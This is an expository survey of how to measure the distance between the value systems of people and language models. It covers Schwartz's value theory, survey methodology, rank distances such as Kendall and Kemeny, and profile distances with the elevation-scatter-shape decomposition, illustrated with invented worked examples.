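# Measuring how far apart two value systems are, for humans and AI models

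## Value systems and what a distance between them must do

A value system is a set of values together with the priorities that a person, a group or an AI model gives them. Social scientists have compared the value systems of individuals and nations for decades, mostly with questionnaires. In the past few years, researchers have given the same questionnaires to large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, to see how close a model's answers are to those of some human population. To make such a comparison, they need a way to represent each value system, such as a list of scores, and a distance, which is a rule that turns two representations into a single number. Researchers use several representations and many rules, which can lead to different conclusions from the same answers. To choose among them, a researcher needs some idea of what a value is and what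 the number is for.

### Values as priorities

*Large language model psychometrics*, a review by Ye, Jin and colleagues (2025), reports that researchers studying values in language models most often use the theory of the psychologist Shalom Schwartz. In *Basic Human Values*, Schwartz describes values as desirable goals that hold across situations, differ in importance and guide people's lives. A value such as honesty can matter at work, in sport and in politics, whereas an attitude concerns a particular thing, such as a tax or a political party. People also rank their values by importance, and Schwartz treats this ranking as part of what characterises a person.

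Schwartz distinguishes ten basic values. Universalism (the welfare of all people and of nature) and benevolence (the welfare of the people one deals with often) form the group self-transcendence. The opposite group, self-enhancement, consists of power (status and control over people and resources) and achievement (personal success by social standards). Self-direction (independent thought and action) and stimulation (novelty and excitement) form openness to change, which conflicts with conservation, the group containing security, conformity and tradition. Hedonism (the pursuit of pleasure) has elements of both openness to change and self-enhancement.

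Schwartz's ten values lie on a circle. Neighbouring values are compatible, because one action can often serve both, and values on opposite sides conflict, because pursuing one tends to obstruct the other. For example, someone who seeks success may have little time to help a friend. Schwartz reports evidence for this arrangement in samples from 67 nations. People in these samples differ a good deal in which values they put first, but much less in which values go together. *A Repository of Schwartz Value Scales with Instructions and an Introduction* (Schwartz, 2021) describes the circle as a continuum that researchers may divide into as many values as they find useful, so the borders between neighbours are partly a convention. A refined version of the theory has 19 values.

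Relative priority matters because most actions serve some values and work against others. Schwartz illustrates this with a laboratory game in which 90 participants in Israel divided money between themselves and an unidentified member of their group. To cooperate, participants gave up a little of their own possible gain so that the other person received the maximum. Among participants who scored high on benevolence and low on power, 87% cooperated. In the other three groups, including those who scored high on both values, the rate was between 35% and 43%. With only 90 people split into four groups, the percentages are rough, but the gap is large and suggests that a benevolence score predicts little unless one also knows the person's scores on competing values.

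Researchers usually measure these priorities with Schwartz's Portrait Values Questionnaire, or PVQ. Each item briefly describes a person, such as someone for whom it is important to be rich. Respondents rate how much this person is like them by choosing one of six options, from "not like me at all" to "very much like me". Researchers code the options as numbers, commonly 1 to 6, and average the scores of the items that belong to each value. The result is a value profile, a list of one score per value. Versions with 21, 40 and 57 items are in use.

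When people rate values, some call nearly everything important, while others keep to the middle of the scale. Schwartz (2023), in *A Proposal for Measuring Value Orientations across Nations*, therefore advises researchers to correct for scale use before they compare people or groups. One correction is centring, which subtracts a respondent's average score from each of their value scores, leaving only the relative importance of each value. Rankings give only relative importance to begin with, whereas ratings also give an absolute level. Whether that level is information or noise depends on the respondent, and no formula can determine which it is.

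Two other surveys supply much of the human data in this field. Since 1981, the World Values Survey has interviewed representative national samples in almost 120 societies about topics including religion, family, work, democracy and tolerance. Its eighth wave began in January 2024. Its joint data with the European Values Study cover more than 156,000 respondents in 92 countries or regions for 2017 to 2022, according to the European study's *new dataset versions*. The World Values Survey's strength is its samples, but many of its questions ask for opinions on particular matters. Schwartz doubts that basic values can be inferred from such answers, since several values may lie behind any one opinion. His example is a four-item index by the political scientist Ronald Inglehart that sorts people into materialists and post-materialists. When researchers replaced the item "fighting rising prices"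 with "creating more jobs", the number of people in each class changed substantially, in a direction that depended on whether inflation or unemployment was the main concern at the time.

The other survey comes from Geert Hofstede, a Dutch scholar of national cultures. In BBVA OpenMind's *The concept of culture*, Hofstede recounts starting with more than 100,000 questionnaires from IBM employees in 40 countries and trying, without much success, to analyse them person by person. The data made far more sense as country averages. Hofstede's model now has six dimensions, among them individualism and power distance (how far people accept unequal power). These dimensions describe societies, and applying them to individuals is, in Hofstede's view, a plain error, because answers that correlate across countries often do not correlate across people. Hofstede also demanded matched samples, which are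 groups alike in everything measurable except nationality. When two researchers were surprised at how much Arab students differed from the IBM employees of around 1970, Hofstede replied that the two groups were not comparable.

Comparing a language model's answers with the published country scores is at least as doubtful by that standard, because nobody has a matched sample of models from each nation. Three scales of the current questionnaire also showed low internal consistency when Gerlach and Eriksson (2021), in *Measuring Cultural Dimensions*, gave them to 22,863 people in 57 countries. They calculated Cronbach's alpha, which measures whether the items of a scale rise and fall together. Researchers usually want at least 0.70, but the values were 0.04 for individualism, −0.71 for power distance and 0.31 for indulgence.

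These frameworks also do not convert into one another, so any distance between value systems is a distance within a particular framework. *GYROval* (Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues, 2026), which reviews fourteen instruments for measuring values in models, points out that a score on Schwartz's self-direction has no counterpart on Inglehart's map of cultures.

### How a language model answers a survey

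A researcher begins by giving the model a text, called a prompt. For example, Rozen, Bezalel and colleagues (2024), in *Do LLMs have Consistent Values?*, gave models all 57 portraits of the longest PVQ at once and told them to rate each from 1 to 6 without explaining. From the prompt, a model computes a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. A researcher with access to these probabilities can read the probability of each answer option directly, without having the model generate an answer. *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models* (2023) defines a model's survey response as this probability distribution over the options.

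More often the researcher lets the program draw a token at random according to the probabilities, and repeats the question many times. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. If the model gives option i a raw score zᵢ, the probability of drawing it at temperature T is

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σₖ exp(zₖ/T).

Suppose three options have raw scores of 2, 1 and 0. At a temperature of T = 1, their probabilities are about 67%, 24% and 9%. At T = 0.5, they are about 87%, 12% and 2%, and as T approaches zero, the top option's probability approaches 100%. Changing T keeps the options in the same order but changes the spread of the answers, so the spread partly reflects the researcher's choice of T.

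Researchers cannot always choose the temperature. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.7 no longer supports the parameter, and ran the GPT-5 family at the default temperature. In *The One-Word Census* (2026), 47 of 105 routes to models ignored a request for temperature zero. Even where the setting works, small differences in how servers batch their computations can change the output. Didenko and colleagues cite a test in which 1,000 runs of one model at temperature zero produced 80 different texts. Researchers can also avoid sampling by asking the model to state a probability for each option, as *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026) did alongside the ordinary request for one answer.

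The last ingredient is the persona, a description of the person the model is to play. Rozen and colleagues tried names, demographic details, short biographies written by the models themselves, and a sentence stating one thing the person values. In *Teaching Values to Machines*, Yehudai, Rozen and Gera (2026) told seven models to imagine being a person who greatly values power, tradition, or another of Schwartz's ten values. They did this for all ten and ran each prompt 100 times.

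The result is a file of completed questionnaires, which a researcher can interpret in two ways. The first treats the model as one respondent who has filled in the same form many times, so the average is the model's profile and the scatter around it is noise. The second treats each run as a separate person, so the file is a sample from a population and the scatter is diversity of opinion. The arithmetic can be identical, but the human counterpart is a single person under the first interpretation and a population, with its disagreements, under the second.

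The population reading treats each answer as a random draw from the people who match the persona, as *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) explains. A simulated respondent would then be no more predictable from the persona than a real one is. When the model has no persona, the evidence is against this assumption. *Can Open-Weight Large Language Models (LLMs) Simulate Human Survey Populations?* (2026) used entropy to measure the spread of answers to a six-item questionnaire with five options per item. Entropy is 0 bits if everyone answers alike and 2.32 bits if all five options are equally common. It was 2.20 bits for real people and 1.24 for a model without a persona. Using personas conditioned on one other questionnaire raised the model's figure to 2.01, and raising the temperature brought no comparable improvement.

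Personas restore the spread, but they change what the researcher is measuring. Yehudai and colleagues built their simulated populations partly from human data. They weighted the ten value prompts by how often each value dominates in people, and used the model without a value prompt to represent the 53% of people who have no single dominant value. Similarity to the human pattern of relations among values averaged 82.8 out of 100 with these weights and 79.4 with equal ones. The prompts repeat Schwartz's descriptions of the values. These scores are good evidence that models can simulate people with various values, but much weaker evidence about the values a model expresses without a persona, which is what most people mean by "the model's values". In either case, 300 runs provide less information than 300 interviews, because one model's repeated answers to the same question are not independent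 draws from a population.

### Five things to compare

The simplest thing to extract from the questionnaires is a ranking of the values from most to least important. A profile keeps the scores themselves, so it also records how much higher the first value scored than the second.

Averages hide disagreement. If everyone in one country answers 4 and people in another split evenly between 2 and 6, both countries average 4. The difference is visible in the answer distribution, which is the share of respondents or of repeated answers on each option.

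Value structure is the pattern of relations among values, for instance whether respondents who rate power highly tend to rate benevolence low. Estimating it takes many respondents, or many runs of a model. It doesn't show which values rank highest, so two populations with opposite priorities could have the same structure. *Beyond Value Benchmarks* (2026) compares structures by giving people and models the same 140 statements about morality to sort.

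Reward functions come from a different tradition, the study of artificial agents. A reward function assigns a number to each step an agent can take, and so defines what the agent should pursue. Unlike a profile, which lists abstract priorities, a reward function has consequences for every choice. This makes it possible to measure regret, which is how much an agent loses, judged by one set of values, when it acts on another. However, a questionnaire can't provide a reward function, so researchers would have to infer it from the choices that people or language models make.

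### Metrics, pseudometrics and scales

Mathematicians reserve the word *metric* for a distance d that satisfies these conditions for all objects x, y and z:

- d(x, y) ≥ 0, and d(x, y) = 0 exactly when x and y are the same;
- d(x, y) = d(y, x);
- d(x, z) ≤ d(x, y) + d(y, z).

The last condition, the triangle inequality, lets us infer limits on one distance from two others. If a model lies 0.5 from Norway and Norway lies 0.3 from Sweden, the model can be at most 0.8 from Sweden. Some popular scores, such as one minus the correlation between profiles, don't satisfy this condition. If x and y correlate at 0.71, y and z also at 0.71, and x and z at 0, the distances are 0.29, 0.29 and 1, and the first two add up to much less than the third. Such a score may still describe one pair well, but it is poorly suited to mapping several value systems together. Symmetry suits a measure of how far apart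 two value systems are, but it suits regret less well, since I may lose more by your acting for me than you would lose by my acting for you.

A pseudometric keeps these rules, except that two different objects may be at distance zero. Most useful distances between value systems are pseudometrics, and choosing one means deciding which differences do not count as differences in values. For example, if a researcher centres each profile by subtracting its mean, the profiles 3, 2, 1 and 6, 5, 4 both become 1, 0, −1, and the distance between them is zero. Centring is appropriate if the second respondent just tends to give high ratings, but not if that respondent cares more about everything.

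The questionnaire's response scale also limits which calculations are meaningful. An ordinal scale gives only the order of the options, while on an interval scale equal steps also represent equal differences, so averages and gaps between scores are meaningful. It is unclear which kind the PVQ has. Four of its six options express degrees of likeness and only two express unlikeness, because pretests had shown that respondents use the positive side more. The step from "not like me" to "a little like me" may not be the same size as the step from "like me" to "very much like me".

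Changing the numbers assigned to the answer options can reverse a comparison between two respondents, even if the options keep their order. If one respondent answers two items with 2 and 5, and another answers both with 4, their averages are 3.5 and 4, so the second scores higher. If the top two options are coded as 7 and 9 instead of 5 and 6, the first respondent's average rises to 4.5 and the first scores higher. Nearly everyone who uses the PVQ averages its answers, which treats the scale as an interval scale by assuming that the steps between options are equal. This is probably tolerable where the steps are roughly even. A method that uses only the order of single answers doesn't need this assumption, but it ignores how strongly people hold their values.

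### From a number to a conclusion

We can compare metrics using a small invented example. It gives the average scores of a human population P and two language models on five of Schwartz's ten values, each scored from 1 to 6.

| | Benevolence | Self-direction | Security | Achievement | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Population P | 5.0 | 4.5 | 4.2 | 3.6 | 2.7 |
| Model A | 5.9 | 5.6 | 5.4 | 5.1 | 4.6 |
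| Model B | 4.4 | 4.6 | 4.5 | 3.3 | 3.2 |

Which model is closer to the population depends on the metric, and there is a case for either answer. Model A's scores put the five values in the same order as the population's, but they are all higher, especially for power. Model B's scores are closer to the population's on every value, but benevolence, which the population ranks first, comes third.

Suppose that a metric favours one of them, and that a developer announces on this basis that the model's values are close to those of the population. The announcement goes well beyond the number. It rests on five premises:

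1. The metric keeps the differences that matter and drops those that do not.
2. The questions measure the same thing in the people and in the model.
3. The model's answers are stable.
4. The answers bear on conduct.
5. The population, and the yardstick for calling a distance small, are apt.

The arithmetic is relevant only to the metric, and even there it cannot determine which differences matter. Model A's high scores should be discounted if they arise because the model tends to agree with any portrait it is shown. But if they mean that the model would favour power more than the population does whenever power is at stake, discounting them hides the difference we want to measure.

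Psychologists already check whether questions measure the same thing in different human groups, a condition called measurement invariance. Ye and colleagues consider it a particularly fundamental concern when the respondent is a model. A person who reads a portrait can compare it with their own life, but it is unclear what a model compares it with. We also can't assume that a model's answers are stable, since Rozen and colleagues found that agreement with human data depended on the prompt.

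There is reasonable evidence that people's answers are linked to how they act. Besides the game with money, Schwartz lists studies that connect value priorities with voting, choice of occupation and environmental behaviour, among other things. There is less evidence for models, and so far it is less encouraging. Didenko and colleagues cite a study in which the values researchers elicited from models correlated below 0.3 with the models' behaviour in a donation task. A model could therefore give the same questionnaire answers as a population and still act quite differently from its members.

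The choice of which population to compare a model with, and of what counts as a large distance, depends on purpose as much as on measurement. Closeness to a national average may be of little use to a minority within the nation, or to users who live elsewhere. Distances also have no natural unit. Model B's scores differ from the population's by at most 0.6 of a point on a scale from 1 to 6, which is small relative to the scale but large if the averages of most human populations lie within 0.3 of a point of one another.

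## Comparing the order in which values are ranked

Early surveys mostly asked people to rank values. In the late 1960s, the social psychologist Milton Rokeach drew up two lists of 18 values each, one of goals in life, such as freedom, and one of ways of behaving, such as honesty. Respondents ordered each list by how important the values were to them as guiding principles. Schwartz's questionnaires ask for ratings instead, but researchers can sort these into a ranking.

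A ranking records priorities, which matter most when two values conflict, as honesty and kindness do when the truth would hurt someone. A ranking also stays the same if a respondent scores generously by adding a point to every value. But only ranking the values directly removes the effect of scale use completely, because recoding the answer options can change the order of scores that average several items.

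Direct ranking is demanding, however. Ranking 18 values means settling 153 pairwise comparisons, and respondents cannot call two values equally important or reject one altogether. In *The measurement of values in surveys*, Alwin and Krosnick compared ratings with rankings, using data from the 1980 General Social Survey in the United States. The two methods gave a similar order for the sample as a whole but implied different underlying patterns of preference. In *Rankings, ratings and the measurement of values*, Maio, Roese and colleagues (1996) reported evidence that ratings are the more valid measure. The choice of method therefore probably matters little for the average order of a population, but it may matter more for individuals.

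### Two distances between rankings

The Kendall distance K is the number of pairs of values that two rankings put in opposite orders. It is also the smallest number of swaps between neighbouring positions that turns one ranking into the other. Spearman's footrule F is the total number of places by which the values move:

F(x, y) = Σᵢ |x(i) − y(i)|,

where x(i) is the rank of value i in ranking x. The invented scores from the previous section give these ranks:

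| | Benevolence | Self-direction | Security | Achievement | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Population P | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Model A | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Model B | 3 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 |

Model A is at distance 0 from the population by either measure. Model B reverses the order of two of the 10 pairs, benevolence and self-direction, and benevolence and security, so K = 2. Benevolence moves two places and the other two values move one each, so F = 4, out of a maximum of 12 for five values.

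Researchers often report a correlation instead, which is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for opposite ones. For n values, Kendall's tau is 1 − 4K/(n(n − 1)), which gives 0.6 for Model B. Spearman's rho is 1 − 6Σd²/(n(n² − 1)), where d is the difference between a value's two ranks. Squaring d gives large differences in rank more weight. For Model B, the nonzero squared differences are 4, 1 and 1, so rho is 0.7. The two coefficients are on different scales, so a tau of 0.6 in one study and a rho of 0.7 in another may describe the same pair of rankings.

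Persi Diaconis and Ronald Graham proved that K ≤ F ≤ 2K for any two rankings. Model B is at the upper limit, and a complete reversal of five values is near the lower one, with K = 10 and F = 12. Kumar and Vassilvitskii (2010), in *Generalized Distances between Rankings*, computed both distances for the top ten results of about 80,000 web searches and found a correlation of 0.96 between them. Still, which model is closer to P can depend on the distance used. A model that swaps benevolence and achievement but otherwise agrees with P has K = 5 and F = 6, while a model that moves security and achievement above benevolence and self-direction has K = 4 and F = 8. K is easier to interpret for values because each unit is a conflict that the two value systems would settle differently.

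### Ties and partial lists

Both distances assume that no two values are tied, but ties are common in questionnaire data. In the 21-item PVQ, most values have only two items, so a respondent's scores move in half-point steps. Kumar and Vassilvitskii broke ties arbitrarily in their experiments, but *A Weighted Correlation Index for Rankings with Ties* (2014) rejects this practice. If a respondent gives all five values the same score, their Kendall distance from P could be anything from 0 to 10, depending on how the researcher breaks the ties.

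The mathematicians John Kemeny and Laurie Snell proposed a distance that handles ties. A pair of values adds 0 if both rankings have it in the same relation, 1 if only one ranking has it tied, and 2 if the rankings put it in opposite orders (Kawashima and Sukegawa, 2026, *Condorcet-type properties of the linear ordering problem with ties*). Without ties, this is twice the Kendall distance, so Model B is at 4 out of 20. The respondent with five equal scores is at 10, halfway. According to *Kemeny median rankings with ties under constraints on the buckets* (Romano, Coraggio and colleagues, 2026), Kemeny and Snell proved that no other measure satisfies their axioms. The axioms require, among other things, a metric that does not change when someone relabels the items. *Contextual Value Alignment via Multilayer Combinatorial Fusion* (2026) uses this distance to combine rankings from several AI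 agents, because the agents' scores can tie.

Bansal and Fernández-Baca (2008), in *Computing Distances Between Partial Rankings*, describe a version of the Kendall distance that adds an adjustable penalty p for each pair tied in only one ranking. With p = ½, it is half the Kemeny distance. With p = 0, a ranking that ties every value would agree perfectly with every other ranking, and *Designing Rules to Pick a Rule* (2025) adds a penalty of ½ to prevent this. Any smaller penalty would violate the triangle inequality. With five values, for example, a ranking without ties and its reverse are 10 apart, and each is 10p from the all-tied ranking, so the inequality requires 20p ≥ 10, or p ≥ ½.

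A tie can also mean that the respondent was never asked to compare the two values. Someone who picks the five most important of twelve values ranks each of those five above each of the other seven, which gives an order for 35 of the 66 pairs. We don't know how they would order the values within either set, so coding the remaining 31 pairs as ties would treat missing information as indifference. Romano and colleagues therefore let researchers leave out pairs that a respondent did not compare.

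*Comparing Top k Lists* (Fagin, Kumar and Sivakumar, 2003) defines distances for lists that give only the first k items in order. An item on a list counts as ahead of any item missing from it, and each pair that the two lists order differently adds 1 to the distance. If both items are on one list and neither is on the other, the penalty is again a number p, with 0 as the optimistic choice and ½ as the neutral one. P's top two values are benevolence and self-direction, and Model B's are self-direction and security. The lists conflict on how benevolence ranks against self-direction and against security, so their distance is 2.

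### Weighting the disagreements

In the plain Kendall distance, every reversed pair counts equally. Kumar and Vassilvitskii allow a swap near the top to count more than one near the bottom. Suppose that swapping first and second place counts as 1, and swapping second and third counts as 0.5. Each value's weight is the average of these numbers over the places it moved, and each reversed pair adds the product of its two values' weights to the distance. In Model B's ranking, benevolence has moved two places, so its weight is (1 + 0.5) / 2 = 0.75. Self-direction and security have each moved one place, and their weights are 1 and 0.5. The distance is 0.75 × 1 + 0.75 × 0.5 = 1.125, instead of 2.

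Giving more weight to the top ranks is harder to justify for values than for search results, where few people look at the tenth link. Knowing that a population ranks power last may be as important as knowing what it ranks first, especially if the concern is that a model might rank power higher.

Weights for similarity suit values better. Kumar and Vassilvitskii multiply each reversed pair by the dissimilarity D of its two items:

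K_D = Σ Dᵢⱼ, summed over the reversed pairs.

They also suggest defining D as the length of the shortest path between two items in a graph. Schwartz's circle is such a graph, with values in the order self-direction, stimulation, hedonism, achievement, power, security, conformity (with tradition in the same segment), benevolence, universalism, and back to self-direction. Achievement and power are one step apart. Self-direction and security are four steps apart, the maximum with nine segments.

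Two models might each differ from P by one swap, the first exchanging achievement and power and the second exchanging self-direction and security. The plain Kendall distance is 1 for both, but the similarity-weighted distance is 1 for the first and 4 for the second. This seems right, because neighbouring values such as achievement and power seldom conflict, so their order rarely affects a decision. The order of self-direction and security can matter much more, for example when a government considers restricting protest. Model B's two reversals are each two steps wide, so its weighted distance is 4 out of a possible 26, a slightly smaller share than the unweighted 2 out of 10. The weighted distances depend on treating the segments as evenly spaced, which is a convention.

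### Near-ties and absolute priorities

Model B's averages for self-direction, security and benevolence are 4.6, 4.5 and 4.4. If benevolence had averaged 4.7, the whole ranking would match the population's and the distance would be 0. Differences this small can easily be noise. Suppose each score varies between runs with a standard deviation of 0.5, independently of the others, and the researcher averages 50 runs. The standard error of the difference between two averages is 0.5 × √(2/50) = 0.1. Even if the true averages are those in the table, a repeat of the experiment would put security above self-direction about 16% of the time.

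Treating scores within, say, 0.15 of each other as tied does not solve this, because the ranking can become inconsistent. Self-direction would tie with security, and security with benevolence, but self-direction would still rank above benevolence. Bhamidipati and Pal's *Comparing Scores Intended for Ranking* extends the Kendall distance to include the spacing between scores. This keeps near-ties from distorting the distance, but the distance then depends on how each respondent uses the rating scale, which rankings avoid. It is simpler to recompute the ranking on many random resamples of the answers and report the range of distances.

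Near-ties can also look like incoherence. In *The Staircase of Ethics*, Wu, Sheng and colleagues (2025) gave nine language models 3,302 moral dilemmas, each with five steps of rising stakes and a choice between two actions at every step. Three language models, two of them among the nine tested, had labelled the actions with values such as care, fairness or sanctity (purity). DeepSeek-V3 chose care over sanctity 59% of the time, sanctity over fairness 57%, and care over fairness 52%. Wu and colleagues call this pattern non-transitive and infer that models do not rely on stable moral principles. But all three results fit the order care, sanctity, fairness. They would form a cycle only if fairness beat care. Care beat fairness by a smaller margin than it beat sanctity, which may be surprising but concerns the strength of the preferences rather than their order.

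Rankings have a more basic limitation that better data would not remove. They don't show how much more one value matters than another. For example, two agents could have identical rankings, with honesty first and helpfulness second, but one never lies, while the other gives honesty only slightly more weight and will tell a small lie to prevent a large harm. Every distance in this section would be 0 for these agents, yet they act differently whenever a small lie would help a great deal. A ranking also does not show whether the first value outweighs the second and third combined. For the same reason, Model A's distance can be 0 even though it rates power at 4.6 and the population rates it at 2.7.

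### Rankings of the same values by models and people

A model may also rank values differently in different situations. In the study by Wu and colleagues, most models kept roughly the same overall order as the stakes rose: care, fairness, sanctity, authority, liberty, loyalty. Preferences between particular pairs of values were less stable. Llama-3-70B, for example, chose authority over liberty 62% of the time at the first step and 33% at the last. The overall order also partly reflects which values the dilemmas set against each other. On average, the models chose sanctity over fairness 57% of the time when the two conflicted, although fairness ranked higher overall. The study had no human participants, so it doesn't show whether people's rankings change in the same way.

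Yamani, Baslyman and Ahmed (2025), in *Are We Aligned?*, compared how models and people rank principles for AI systems, such as fairness, privacy and safety. The human answers came from an earlier survey of 607 people representative of the United States and 140 AI practitioners. The researchers started with 23 models, mostly from 2024, and selected the eight that answered most consistently to do the full set of tasks. They ran each prompt 50 times.

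The first task was to choose the five most important of twelve values. Yamani and colleagues ranked the values by how often each was chosen. Spearman's rho between the models and the practitioners ranged from 0.69 to 0.88, and between the models and the US sample from 0.37 to 0.53. With twelve values, rho must reach about 0.59 to be statistically significant, so the correlations with the US sample could be due to chance. The ranks also hide how uneven the gaps between values are, because privacy and human autonomy are one rank apart, just as fairness and safety are. The models chose fairness in 99% of their answers, safety in 98%, transparency in 97%, accountability in 94%, privacy in 88% and human autonomy in 12%.

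In the second task, the models rated seven values in each of four settings, which were medicine, banking, marketing and streaming. Yamani and colleagues conclude that the models were closer to the practitioners overall, but the published correlations for the eight models average 0.70 with the US sample and 0.68 with the practitioners. When the models had to choose between conflicting values, the averages were 0.84 with the US sample and 0.86 with the practitioners. Only in the first task, then, were the models clearly closer to the practitioners. The correlations for the ratings are also hard to interpret because they pool the four settings. Models and people agreed that the values matter most in medicine and least in streaming, which alone would produce a positive correlation even if a model ordered the values differently from people within each setting.

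In the last task, the models ranked software requirements that embodied six of the values. Yamani and colleagues compared each value's rank in this task with its rank in the ratings. The two ranks were equal in 17.7% of 192 comparisons and at most two places apart in 78%. Two unrelated rankings of six values would give about 17% and 67%, so the order in which these models rated values in the abstract was a poor guide to how they ranked the requirements.

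Comparing rankings within each context would avoid the pooling problem, but it takes many respondents. *ValueCompass* (Shen, Knearem and colleagues, 2024) asked people and five models how far AI assistants should uphold each of 56 values in 28 contexts (seven countries by four topics). It had 112 human respondents, or four per context, which is far too few to rank 56 values in any one context, and it compared ratings instead.

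### Populations without a single ranking

So far the population's ranking has come from its average scores, but the averages may not reflect what most of its members prefer. Suppose that population P consists of three equal groups with these scores:

| | Benevolence | Self-direction | Security |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | 6.0 | 5.0 | 2.5 |
| Group 2 | 3.5 | 5.0 | 4.5 |
| Group 3 | 5.5 | 3.5 | 5.6 |
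| Average | 5.0 | 4.5 | 4.2 |

The averages are those of P. Two thirds of the people rank benevolence above self-direction, two thirds rank self-direction above security, and two thirds rank security above benevolence. The majority preferences form a cycle, so no single ranking agrees with all of them.

A common way to define a consensus is the Kemeny median, the ranking with the smallest total distance from the individual rankings. Finding it is computationally hard when there are many items, but a computer can check all 3,628,800 tie-free orders of ten values. This example has three medians, because each group's own order has the same minimal total distance. On these three values, Model A has the order of group 1 and Model B has the order of group 2, so both match a consensus ranking exactly, although by the averages only Model A does. *Designing Rules to Pick a Rule* notes that, with cyclic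 preferences, any rule that treats all voters and all options alike sometimes has to return several strict rankings or a tie.

Even a unique median can misrepresent a divided population. Romano and colleagues point out that if 51 of 100 people put one value above another and 49 do the reverse, the median puts the first value strictly ahead. *Eliciting Kemeny Rankings* (2023) describes an extreme case where half the voters hold one order, the other half hold its exact reverse, and a fixed rule breaks the tie. Removing a single voter can then reverse the entire consensus, which would move a model that matched it from distance 0 to the maximum distance.

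A researcher can avoid using a consensus ranking by measuring the model's distance from each person's ranking and averaging the results. In the evenly split population, however, this average is the same for every model, because half the people disagree with the model on each pair of values. With five values, there are 10 pairs, so the average distance is always 5.

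## Comparing the strength given to each value

Model A ranked the values in the same order as the population, unlike Model B. If we also compare how strongly each value is held, the choice of measure determines which model is closer to the population.

### Distances and similarities

Let x and y be two profiles of n values, where xᵢ is the first profile's score for value i. Manhattan distance adds up the gaps between the scores:

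M(x, y) = Σᵢ |xᵢ − yᵢ|.

Euclidean distance squares the gaps, adds them and takes the square root:

D(x, y) = √Σᵢ (xᵢ − yᵢ)².

Euclidean distance is the straight-line distance between two value systems plotted as points, with one dimension for each value. Because the gap on each value is squared, large gaps get more weight. For example, a gap of one point on a single value and gaps of a quarter of a point on four values both have a Manhattan distance of 1, but their Euclidean distances are 1 and 0.5. Euclidean distance suits a researcher who worries more about one large gap than about several small ones.

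Cosine similarity depends on the angle between the profiles, seen as arrows from the origin:

cos(x, y) = Σᵢ xᵢyᵢ / (√Σᵢ xᵢ² · √Σᵢ yᵢ²).

It equals 1 when one profile is a positive multiple of the other. The Pearson correlation r is the cosine similarity of the two profiles after centring. In the running example, the four measures give these results against P:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
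| Manhattan distance | 6.6 | 1.8 |
| Euclidean distance | 3.05 | 0.89 |
| Cosine similarity | 0.994 | 0.995 |
| Pearson correlation | 0.999 | 0.87 |

Model B is much closer to the population by both distances, but Model A has the higher correlation with it. Cosine similarity is nearly the same for both models because scores from 1 to 6 are all positive, so the arrows all point in roughly the same direction. A respondent who gave P's five scores in reverse order, with power at 5.0 and benevolence at 2.7, would have a cosine similarity of 0.93 with P but a Pearson correlation of −0.94.

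The distances are hard to interpret without a maximum. Budescu (1980), in *Some New Measures of Profile Dissimilarity*, divides the Euclidean distance by the largest one the scale allows. For five values scored from 1 to 6, that maximum is about 11.2, which gives 0.27 for Model A and 0.08 for Model B. A second index in the paper divides by the largest distance any profile could have from a chosen standard. With P as the standard, the maximum is about 7.5 and the results are 0.41 and 0.12. The second index is asymmetric, which fits a claim that a model is like a population, because the population is the standard in such a claim.

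In *A Comparison of Measures for Assessing Profile Similarity in Dyads*, Carlier, Karch and colleagues (2024) collected 88 measures and applied them to emotion ratings from couples and from people in different cultures. They kept 43 and grouped them by how similarly they behaved. Manhattan and Euclidean distance fell into one cluster, and cosine similarity and the rank correlations into another. The Pearson correlation behaved differently across data sets, so they recommend Spearman's rank correlation instead. They also advise researchers who are unsure to try two very different measures and see whether the conclusion changes. The conclusion does change in the running example, and an analysis from the 1950s explains why.

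### Elevation, scatter and shape

In 1953, the psychologists Lee Cronbach and Goldine Gleser published what became the standard account of profile similarity, following their 1952 technical report *Similarity between persons and related problems of profile analysis*. They distinguished three ways profiles can differ. Elevation is a profile's average score, scatter is the spread of its scores around that average, and shape is its pattern of highs and lows. The squared Euclidean distance between two profiles is the exact sum of one term for each of these differences.

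To derive the split, write each score as the profile's average plus a deviation, so that xᵢ = x̄ + aᵢ and yᵢ = ȳ + bᵢ. The gap on value i is then (x̄ − ȳ) + (aᵢ − bᵢ). Squaring the gaps and adding them produces a cross term, 2(x̄ − ȳ)Σ(aᵢ − bᵢ), but this is zero because deviations from an average sum to zero. What remains is

D² = n(x̄ − ȳ)² + Σᵢ (aᵢ − bᵢ)².

Now let s = √Σaᵢ² be the scatter of the first profile and t = √Σbᵢ² that of the second. By the definition of the correlation, Σaᵢbᵢ = rst. The last sum is therefore s² + t² − 2rst, which equals (s − t)² + 2st(1 − r). Altogether,

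D² = n(x̄ − ȳ)² + (s − t)² + 2st(1 − r).

The terms are, in order, the contributions of elevation, scatter and shape. Population P has an average of 4.0 and a scatter of 1.77. Model A has an average of 5.32 and a scatter of 0.99, and Model B has an average of 4.0 and a scatter of 1.38.

| | Elevation | Scatter | Shape | Total D² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 8.71 | 0.61 | under 0.01 | 9.32 |
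| Model B | 0 | 0.15 | 0.65 | 0.80 |

Elevation makes up 93% of Model A's squared distance. Centring removes that term and leaves 0.61 for Model A and 0.80 for Model B, so Model A becomes slightly closer. The correlation goes further and removes differences in scatter as well. If we rescale both centred profiles to a length of 1, their squared distance is 2(1 − r), which is 0.002 for Model A and 0.26 for Model B. (The square root of this quantity satisfies the triangle inequality, unlike 1 − r.)

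In the raw comparison, we assume that a model's 4.6 for power means the same as a person's 4.6. In the centred comparison, we assume that only the gaps between scores reflect values, not their overall level. Model A rates benevolence 1.3 points above power, whereas the population rates it 2.3 points above, and this difference counts against the model. The correlation also ignores the overall size of the gaps, as if it reflected only how the respondent uses the scale. A model whose scores had P's pattern but all lay between 3.98 and 4.02 would correlate perfectly with P, although it would be almost indifferent between benevolence and power. If a model gave every value the same score, the correlation would be undefined.

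In practice the components are hard to separate. Model A's average is only 0.68 below the top of the scale, so none of its scores can exceed the average by more than that, and its small scatter may be a side effect of its high elevation. If so, centring would remove only part of the effect of generous scoring.

The centred result is also fragile. With 50 runs and the same noise between runs as in the ranking example, Model B would come out closer in about 13% of repeat experiments. The raw result would almost never reverse.

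### Whether to centre

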